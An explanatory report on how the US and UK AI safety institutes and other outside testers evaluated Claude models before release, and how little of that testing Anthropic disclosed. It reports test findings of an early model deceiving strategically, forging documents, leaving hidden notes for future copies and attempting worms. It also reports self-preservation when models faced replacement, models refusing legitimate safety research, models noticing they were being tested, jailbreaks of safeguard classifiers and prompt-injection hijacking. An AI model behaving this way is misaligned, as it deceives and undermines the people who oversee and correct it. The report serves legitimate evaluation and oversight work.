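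The researchers put together 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. To find the lengths, they used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and made their own estimates for 21 tasks. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

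probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon (h) of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the longest human task time at which it succeeded with 80% reliability, was about 15 minutes, the longest of the 13 models the researchers tested. These figures imply a β of about 1 (using natural logarithms) and a success rate of roughly 20% on tasks that take a person just under four hours.

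Kwa and colleagues warned that the error bars on any one model's horizon were wide. They were more confident in the overall trend, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. They also found that AI agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than task length would predict. The 59-minute figure is therefore a rough measure of performance on fairly tidy technical work. It is relevant to the autonomy domain of Anthropic's policy and partly to cybersecurity, but not to biological or chemical weapons.

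The *Evaluation reports* index on METR's website also lists a separate report on Claude 3.7, dated April 4, 2025. METR labels it a "Partnership" with Anthropic, whereas it labels its reports on DeepSeek's models "No company involvement". METR does not accept payment for the evaluations. In the card, Anthropic mentions giving METR the capabilities report, but does not mention giving it access to the model before release. The 59-minute figure probably comes from the public version of the model, because the only exceptions that Kwa and colleagues list are older OpenAI models.

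METR has since shown that an outside group can also publish its feedback on Anthropic's internal arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and disclosed that METR had seen redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further nonpublic evidence. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for this access, as the institutes do, so voluntary access does not in itself rule out publication.

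### Later publications by the institutes

As of November 25, 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no post about pre-deployment testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The institute had published posts about tests of several later Claude models, so it had no general rule against naming Anthropic's models. One of its research papers could still include some results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a list of blog titles would not show.

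The evidence on the US side is less direct. In September 2025, Clark wrote to Congress about the value of the US institute's testing and linked to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A government report on the model would have been a better source, so his choice suggests that the institute had not published one by then.

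## Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4: what the card and its addendum say

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025. It put Opus 4, the more capable of the two, under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both models. The blogger Zvi noted in *Claude 4 You* that the card ran to 123 pages and was almost entirely about safety testing. The card's main account of the government tests, in section 7.5, is four sentences long.

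### Section 7.5 of the card

Anthropic reports "joint pre-deployment testing" of Claude Opus 4 by the US and UK institutes. It describes their work as "independent assessments" of potential catastrophic risks in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities.

"Joint" and "independent" can both be accurate. The 2024 evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also joint, but US AISI said each institute "ran independent tests". If the institutes worked the same way in 2025, each would have had its own results on Opus 4. "Independent" could also mean independent of Anthropic, because the section ends by contrasting the institutes' evaluations with the company's "internal safety testing". On either reading, "joint" describes the testing and doesn't imply that the institutes wrote a joint report, even a confidential one.

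The three domains are the ones in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Safeguards are not among them, although both institutes had tried to jailbreak the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrote that it expected "government partners" to help validate its security measures, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* later described such work. Section 7.5 is therefore not a complete list of what the institutes did.

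Anthropic gives no dates, tasks or scores for the government tests, and it does not specify which version of Opus 4 the institutes tested. The version could have affected the results. On one long virology task, Anthropic found that the final models scored higher than the helpful-only versions, so testers who had only a helpful-only version might have underestimated the released model on that task.

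Section 7.5 ends by stating that the institutes "will also receive a minimally redacted copy" of the capabilities report. The future tense implies that Anthropic had not yet sent the report when it finished the card. By then it had already chosen the safeguards for both models, so the institutes could not have commented on the final report before that choice.

The institutes may still have seen much of the evidence earlier. Anthropic repeats its statement that it shares its "complete assessment" of CBRN risks with its "pre-deployment evaluation partners". But the statement describes a general practice and is undated, so it doesn't show what the institutes knew about Opus 4 before the release.

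The card also doesn't show whether the institutes ever received the report. Anthropic corrected other parts of its *System Card* (2025) between the original May edition and the September 2025 edition, but the relevant sentence stayed the same, most likely because nobody thought to update it.

### Differences from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described the testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a paragraph of about the same length. The two accounts differ in several ways:

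| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 only |
| Basis for the testing | Voluntary memorandums | Not mentioned |
| Domains | Those "outlined in our RSP framework" | CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy |
| Use of the results | Informed the ASL decision | "Complement" internal testing |
| Capabilities report | Already provided | "Will also receive" |
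| Redactions | Not mentioned | "Minimally redacted" |
| METR | Also given the report | Not mentioned |

Some of these differences are probably only wording. The domains are the same in both cards. The memorandums were still in place in May 2025, so Anthropic had only left out a detail. The word "redacted" may describe a new restriction or one that Anthropic had not mentioned before. The change from "provided" to "will also receive" is harder to treat as a matter of style, because the two phrases describe different situations.

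#### Claude Sonnet 4

It isn't clear why Anthropic names only Opus 4. The institutes may have tested both models, and Anthropic may have mentioned only the more important one. But it is also plausible that they tested only Opus 4. Anthropic itself ran most of its alignment tests and all of its welfare tests on Opus 4 alone, and it left Sonnet 4 out of its most realistic test of network attacks. Government testers with limited time had the same reason to choose the stronger model. The card is evidence that the institutes tested Opus 4, but not that they tested Sonnet 4.

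This matters because Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with weaker safeguards than Opus 4. The company had adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. To release Sonnet 4 under the weaker standard, Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-3, and some of its evidence was indecisive.

Anthropic repeated its main biology trial with groups of eight to ten people. Those without Claude scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Both figures were under the 2.8 limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged the Opus 4 result too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3.

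The Sonnet 4 figure comes from participants who used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on two long virology tasks. Both scores were in the inconclusive range of 50% to 80%, as were Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The grading also changed between releases. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Deloitte applied an updated rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53. The newer rubric may well be better, but the change shows how much these numbers depend on the graders' choices. Government results for Sonnet 4 would have provided a check on the numbers.

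The card gives even less information about chemical weapons. Anthropic again relied on analysis by the two institutes and did not specify which models they had analysed. If they analysed only Opus 4 and found little chemical risk, Anthropic could reasonably have assumed that the weaker Sonnet 4 posed no greater risk. A worrying result for Opus 4, however, would not have been enough to determine whether Sonnet 4 was also risky. The card does not show which of these happened.

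#### The ASL decision

Section 7.5 does not repeat the earlier card's statement that the institutes' analysis informed the choice of safety level. Taken alone, this omission could suggest that the Opus 4 tests came too late to affect that choice or had little influence on it.

Other parts of the card suggest that the institutes' work had some bearing on the ASL decision. In its account of the decision, Anthropic lists "third-party assessments" among the evidence it gathered, and section 7.5, titled "Third party assessments", names only the institutes as assessors. Anthropic also relied on them for chemical risks, which are part of the CBRN threshold. The missing statement is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic ignored the tests.

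The tests may also have had less influence on Anthropic's choice of protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. A reassuring government result would probably not have changed that plan.

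Anthropic still had to show that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 standard. For CBRN weapons, ASL-4 addresses models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by designing new weapons. Government specialists are well placed to judge whether a model could give such help.

Anthropic based its own conclusion partly on six computational biology tasks. All the models it tested scored clearly below the level of concern on four of them, but a substantial share of the outputs on the other two exceeded the lower of two thresholds. Anthropic also used a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, on which Opus 4 averaged 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, a difference well within the margins of error. The company called these results weak evidence because it did not know what score would be dangerous. One outside expert who questioned several helpful-only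 snapshots for two days thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help specialists to a substantially concerning degree.

Together, these results are reasonable evidence that Opus 4 was not much better than its predecessor at advanced biological work. They are weaker evidence that it was far from the ASL-4 threshold, and an opinion from the institutes on that question would have been useful.

### Other outside testers in the same card

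Anthropic described the government tests more briefly than it usually described work by outside testers. It gave much more space to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, and printed its findings in Apollo's own words.

Anthropic hired Apollo to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. In an eight-point summary, Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. The snapshot also forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying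 it publicly or inside Anthropic.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it had since largely fixed, which made early snapshots too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever configured the model. The fault arose partly because staff had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. Anthropic also objected that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in many of its tests, and that some scenarios were visibly artificial. It still called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning".

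Neither Apollo nor Anthropic repeated these tests on the final model. Based on its own similar tests, Anthropic believed that the released Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models. Readers have to rely on the company for that judgment, but they know what Apollo tested, what it found and why Anthropic thought the finding no longer applied. Readers know none of this about the institutes' tests. If the institutes also tested an early snapshot, their results might need a similar explanation.

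A second organisation, Eleos AI Research, interviewed Opus 4 to explore whether the model might have welfare that deserves moral consideration. Anthropic printed a summary of more than a page. Eleos found that the model usually described itself as uncertain about whether it was conscious, and often asked for more information or safeguards before consenting to its release. Small changes in the questions could change its answers dramatically, and Eleos doubted that such interviews were reliable. Eleos worked mainly with an intermediate snapshot of the model, then checked its findings on the final version. Anthropic could have disclosed the same level of detail about the government tests without revealing anything dangerous.

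In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) went further and included METR's review in its own pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.

The nuclear tests are a closer comparison, because deception and model welfare are less sensitive subjects than weapons. Anthropic still partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration on these tests. In section 7.2.2 of the card, Anthropic states, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations". It repeats that the agency limits what it shares to protect sensitive information, and adds that the results help the two organisations develop safety measures together.

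Readers of that section learn that results exist, that they will stay private, and why. Section 7.5 contains no such policy or explanation. The same reasoning could justify withholding the institutes' findings on biological or chemical weapons. It fits the cybersecurity and autonomy tests less well, because the institutes published detailed results in both areas in 2024.

### The unnamed red-teaming partners

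Anthropic writes in the card that "several of our external red-teaming partners" thought Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had previously tested. (Red-teamers look for weaknesses or dangerous abilities by acting as an adversary would.) The remark appears next to the discussion of biological weapons. Anthropic repeats it in its report on the new safeguards as one of the reasons for adopting ASL-3, attributing it there to "some" partners. If the institutes were among these partners, this would be a published government finding on the most important question about the model.

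Neither document names the partners. The card's wording suggests that they were not the institutes. Anthropic refers to its "external red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners" as though these were separate groups, and uses "pre-deployment testing" for the institutes' work and "red teaming" for sessions such as Deloitte's. Deloitte is a likely source of at least some of the remarks, because its staff noted "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon.

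The two groups could overlap, so this does not exclude the institutes. But there is no reason to include them, and citing the sentence as their view would be unsupported. Zvi quoted the sentence in his review of the card and did not identify the partners either.

### The addendum for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic published an addendum to the card on August 5, 2025, eleven weeks after the original release, to accompany an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the new model's improvements as incremental and, for that reason, reports no new tests with "external government partners" before the release. The phrase does not name the two institutes and, read literally, also covers the nuclear agency.

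Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was fully assessed. A model meets that standard if its improvement in risky areas is equivalent to at least four times as much effective computing power, or if six months' worth of further training and other improvements have accumulated. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy did not require a full assessment. The company voluntarily ran a set of automated tests, but held no new trials with human participants or sessions with outside experts.

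In place of new government tests, Anthropic referred readers to the "third-party assessments conducted for Claude Opus 4", which it said "remain relevant for understanding the model's capability threshold and risk profile". The mention of a capability threshold is another sign that Anthropic thought the institutes' work had a bearing on the safety level of Opus 4. Anthropic also said the assessments were "described in the Claude 4 system card", but the card covers them only in the four sentences of section 7.5.

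### Carrying forward unpublished results

It is reasonable to reuse old test results for a slightly changed model, and repeating every test for every update would be expensive. Doing so here assumes that Opus 4.1 is close to Opus 4 in the abilities the institutes tested, and that the institutes found Opus 4 far enough from any dangerous level that a small improvement would not matter.

Outsiders can partly check the similarity of the two models, because Anthropic published scores for both:

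| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Unusual biological engineering questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard software engineering problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |

The differences are small, some may be due to chance, and not all favour the newer model. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges at least once in 30 attempts. The August test applied the same standard to 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, so it left out at most five of the original 39. Even if Opus 4 had solved all five in May, it should still have solved 17 in August, but Anthropic counted 16. Repeated runs or small changes in the setup can therefore change the score by at least one challenge, so a lead of two is weak evidence of real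 improvement.

These comparisons do not cover chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, for which Anthropic relied on its partners. Anthropic arranged no new government tests of Opus 4.1 before the release, so it had no direct comparison of the two models in these areas. It could only infer from the similar scores elsewhere that little had changed, which is probably reasonable for a modest update.

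Outsiders cannot check the assumption about the safety margin. If the institutes found that Opus 4 could not carry out most steps of a serious cyberattack, a slightly better model would be no cause for concern. If they found that it failed only at the last step, as the UK institute had observed with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one hard challenge, a slight improvement could be enough for it to succeed. Both findings would "remain relevant" to Opus 4.1, but only the second would be a reason to test again.

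Small changes can also add up over several releases. When discussing one of its biology tests, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. The six-month rule in its policy limited how long the company could go without its own full assessment, but the policy set no similar limit on the age of government results. The institutes and Anthropic could judge when the Opus 4 results were too old to rely on, because they had seen them. Readers without access to the results can learn from the addendum that Anthropic still considered them useful in August 2025, and that the institutes had not tested Opus 4.1 before its release.

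## Government findings reported in Anthropic's later documents

On September 12, 2025, five weeks after the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic published a post about its work with the two institutes, including tests of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Later that month, it published a system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that quotes the UK institute's findings. Anthropic has since published much more about government testing of Claude, though mostly about safeguards and alignment and very little about weapons.

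### The September 2025 statements

Both institutes tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic, each institute evaluated several versions "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment". The testers found a range of weaknesses, and some of their attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually, but after one attack it redesigned its safeguards to resist the whole class of similar attacks. When it published the post, it was still using the most recent attack to make improvements.

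These tests are part of the unpublished work on Claude 4, and their results are more serious than anything reported in the card about the institutes' testing. Government staff defeated at least early versions of the safeguards on a model that Anthropic released under the stricter ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic did not disclose how long the attacks took, how often they worked or which institute found which weakness. It gave no dates, but wrote that testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment". The public was never exposed to any weakness that Anthropic fixed before the May release, but other people could have discovered the remaining ones before the testers did. Readers can't tell how many weaknesses testers found after the release, or how serious those were.

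The mention of Opus 4.1 seems to conflict with the August addendum, in which Anthropic reported no new tests with government partners before that model's release. The addendum probably concerned tests of the model's abilities, while the institutes were testing classifiers that protected both models. "Prior to deployment" could also refer to new versions of the classifiers. Either way, the post is not evidence that the institutes tested Opus 4.1's abilities before its release.

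Anthropic disclosed much more about the testers' access in its post than in either card. It gave them models with protections ranging from none to full safeguards, internal documents on known weaknesses, and live classifier scores. The two sides spoke daily during critical phases. The testers also had helpful-only models, which they used to grade harmful answers and measure capabilities. They therefore had deeper access, at least some of the time, than Zach Stein-Perlman had suspected in 2024. But Anthropic was describing a year of cooperation as a whole and did not specify which models it supplied in which form. The post names only Opus 4 and 4.1, so it does not show what access the institutes had to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

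Both governments confirmed the outline of this account. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, apparently published on the same day, confirms that the UK institute received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published on September 25, credits the US institute's evaluations, done in partnership with the UK institute, with "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

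In these September 2025 statements, both institutes endorsed the developers' descriptions of the results but published no findings of their own. They referred readers to Anthropic's post and to OpenAI's parallel post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In late 2024, the institutes had published the results themselves, and the developers had mentioned the testing briefly. The 2025 endorsement makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misrepresented the findings, but it does not show whether Anthropic described the most important ones.

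### Findings in the system cards

Anthropic's cards from September 2025 onwards vary in how much they report about government tests:

| Card | Tester | Subject | Published finding | Author of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 2025) | UK institute | Self-preservation and awareness of being tested | Less self-preservation, more remarks about being tested | UK institute |
| Opus 4.5 (Nov. 2025) | UK institute | Sabotage of AI safety research | No sabotage found | UK institute |
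| Opus 4.5 (Nov. 2025) | US institute | Help with biological threats | None | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 (Nov. 2025) | Both | CBRN, cyber, safeguards and misalignment | None | Anthropic |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Feb. 2026) | Neither | No tests | None | Anthropic |

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The UK institute tested Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Neither of the 2024 joint reports had covered this. The institute received a snapshot on September 22 and the card came out before the end of the month, so the testers had eight days at most. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that the testers wrote their summary "on fairly short notice". It is unclear how close the snapshot was to the final model, because Anthropic's introduction calls it "late" and the summary calls it "early".

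The testers placed the model in invented situations in which it discovered or was told that it would be replaced. They designed and validated an automated judge to identify cases where the model acted to preserve its current state. Sonnet 4 did so 1.9 times as often as the model, and Opus 4.1 did so 3.3 times as often.

The institute gave only these ratios, so a 1.9-fold reduction could mean a fall from 38% of cases to 20%, or from 3.8% to 2%. The institute warned that the absolute numbers would not reflect how the models behave in ordinary use, because it had designed the situations to provoke this behaviour.

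In 16.6% of its outputs, Sonnet 4.5 also commented without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. This complicates the first finding, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. However, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models when the institute asked them directly to tell tests from real use, so it may just have voiced its suspicions more readily.

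Apollo Research also had access to Sonnet 4.5 before release, and Anthropic printed Apollo's summary next to the institute's. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic's own automated tests produced refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of conversations. The figures from the institute, Apollo and Anthropic come from different scenarios and are not comparable, but the institute and Apollo both found a clear increase over Opus 4.1.

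The institute built its tests on an unreleased version of an Anthropic tool and on scenarios Anthropic had written to see whether models would resort to acts such as blackmail, so its work was not fully independent of Anthropic's. Sharing tools makes results easier to compare, but it could also cause both organizations to miss the same problems.

The comparison includes some UK government figures for two models in the Claude 4 family. These figures do not come from the unpublished tests of May 2025, because Opus 4.1 did not exist then. They also do not cover weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy, which the earlier tests did.

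#### Claude Opus 4.5: the UK institute's tests

The UK institute tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. Testing began on November 13, 2025, and lasted eight days. Anthropic included the institute's conclusions in section 6.13 of the system card, which was public by November 24.

The institute found no sabotage by an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 or by Sonnet 4.5. But both models often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. These refusals are a problem because developers increasingly rely on such models for their research.

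The institute extended Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing alignment, so that its simulated sessions resembled real programming work with Claude. Models struggled to tell the harmless simulated sessions from records of actual use. The sabotage scenarios were more realistic than those from the basic version of Petri, but the institute did not report that models found them as hard to recognise as the harmless sessions.

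The snapshot mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. Without extended reasoning, its rate was 12.7%, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With extended reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%. But when asked directly, the snapshot was 2 to 3% more accurate at telling tests from real use, so it may have suspected tests just as often and mentioned its suspicions less.

Sonnet 4.5's rate was 16.6% in September and at least 26.5% in November. The institute used different scenarios in the two tests, and perhaps different snapshots of the model, so a single rate means little outside the comparison for which the institute produced it.

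In the same passage, the institute said that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios, that awareness of testing made the results harder to interpret, and that it had not looked at other ways a misaligned model could cause harm. It called the result "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage safety research.

Anthropic added that the released model mentioned being tested somewhat more often than the snapshot had, so part of the improvement the institute measured had disappeared. Anthropic had seen no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected the institute would again find none. This is a reasonable inference from Anthropic's own tests, but the institute did not check it on the released model before the card came out.

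#### Claude Opus 4.5: the US institute's tests

Anthropic describes the US institute's work on the same model in two sentences. The institute had one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. It assessed whether Opus 4.5 could suggest accurate protocols and propose "novel, creative ideas for biological threats". Anthropic did not report what the institute concluded.

The subsection just before it describes a similar exercise in which one private expert also spent two days questioning the model, and Anthropic did report that result. Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than earlier models and, unlike them, produced some ideas for enhanced biological threats that the expert found credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign. So it was willing to publish a worrying conclusion about biological weapons, in general terms, when it came from a private expert.

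One sentence elsewhere in the card may reflect a US government finding. Anthropic wrote that red-teaming by "various third parties" had shown some increase in risk, but not enough to require more protection. The US institute was probably one of those parties, because the card describes its work as red-teaming. If it was, the sentence still combines the institute's view with those of other parties, and the judgment about protection may be Anthropic's alone.

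The US institute's opinion would have mattered for this model. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but admitted that the decision was "less clear" than it would have liked for biological weapons risk. In a trial with PhD-level experts, those who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet, just short of the ratio of 2 above which Anthropic had decided beforehand the result would be an important signal. Anthropic's other threshold was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, and the experts with Claude averaged 5.8, not far above it.

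Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of the threat, partly because its access to information was restricted. Government specialists face fewer such restrictions, but readers do not know whether the US institute agreed with Anthropic's decision.

Section 7.5 of the card closely follows Section 7.5 of the Claude 4 card, but its list of subjects has ASL-3 safeguards and misalignment in place of autonomy. Of the subjects listed, only misalignment has results attributed to an institute elsewhere in the card.

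The card is less informative about chemical weapons than its predecessors. Anthropic no longer named the institutes as the source of its chemical risk analysis, and wrote only that it relied on "partners".

#### Claude Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17, 2026, without government tests. In the model's card, Anthropic says it did not arrange the kind of testing it had arranged for earlier models because Sonnet 4.6 was "not a frontier model".

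Sonnet 4.6 solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from the Cybench hacking set at least once in 30 attempts, and it passed most of the thresholds that Anthropic used as early signs of dangerous ability in AI research. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier release, generally did as well or better on these tests. Anthropic reported that it had carried out pre-deployment evaluations with government partners on previous models, and it referred readers to the Opus 4.6 card. The decision is easier to defend if those partners found no serious danger in Opus 4.6, because the weaker Sonnet 4.6 was then unlikely to pose any. As with Opus 4.1, readers have to take it on trust that the partners found none.

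#### Later cards in 2026

Anthropic reported government testing in only some of its later cards. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes tests by the UK institute on a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can safely attempt attacks. The card also includes five sets of Anthropic's own cyber tests. Anthropic concluded overall that Opus 5 was better at cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model.

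Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Anthropic thanks its external testers collectively in the card, and neither institute is named in a section title. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed the story and noted that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies.

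Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. That claim can be true only of Anthropic's most advanced models, since Anthropic says no government partner tested Sonnet 4.6 before release.

The gap seems to have been short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on November 9. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on UK AISI testing in the alignment part of the new card.

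The institutes also contribute to the cards indirectly by helping to design tests. In its online summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) reports scores on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and both institutes. The benchmark measures how often an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. These scores are not the institutes' own assessments of the models.

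### What a developer's account leaves to trust

The quoted passages are the most reliable of these accounts. They include comparisons, dates and the institute's own caveats, which a developer might have left out of a summary. The UK institute could also have objected in public if Anthropic had misquoted it. It is still unclear how closely the snapshot matched the released model and what else the institute found.

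When Anthropic describes a finding in its own words, readers also depend on its judgment of how large or important the finding is. In the September post, for example, a "range of vulnerabilities" could mean three or thirty, and readers cannot tell from the word "patched" whether a government tester tried the attack again afterwards. By contrast, the 2024 joint reports gave enough detail for readers to recalculate a score and notice errors in the institutes' figures.

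Anthropic decides which government findings to include, and its choices track the subject of a test more closely than whether the result was favourable. It has disclosed unflattering results, including that government testers broke through early safeguards and that Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than its predecessors to remark that it was being tested. It has published government findings on safeguards and misalignment, but for chemical and biological weapons it has published only that the tests took place. It also left the cyber results for Opus 4.5 unpublished, then reported UK cyber tests for Opus 5.

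This pattern makes it risky to infer the unpublished results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 from the published ones. For example, an encouraging result on sabotage is not evidence about help with weapons.

### Legal duties to report outside tests

Anthropic now treats outside testing partly as legal compliance. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it says it engages external evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The evaluators' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions.

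The California law, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. The law does not clearly require them to publish what the third-party evaluators found. A paragraph like section 7.5 of the Claude 4 card, which names the institutes and the subjects of their tests, would probably satisfy the requirement on third-party involvement.

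The EU code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including any available reports from independent external evaluators, as long as this respects confidentiality and leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Signatories need to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. European officials could therefore see outside evaluations that are not available to the public.

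Neither the law nor the code existed when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. SB 53 also cannot be the reason Anthropic began to quote the UK institute, because the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 cards came out before the law took effect.

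## What the US institute has published since 2024

Since the joint report on o1 in December 2024, the US institute has published at least six reports on named models, all Chinese. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its findings, but three of the six came out after that.

| Published | Model | Developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
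| Dec. 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average |
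| Sept. 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

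The differences in security were much larger. In tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack agents, those running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those running on the American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

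The finding on cost is weaker. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, but this doesn't show how the other American models compared.

CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to America's AI Action Plan, in which the administration directed it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The institute therefore had both an instruction and a political reason to publish on Chinese models. These are grounds for reading its summaries carefully, although some of its later findings were favourable to the Chinese developers.

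### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

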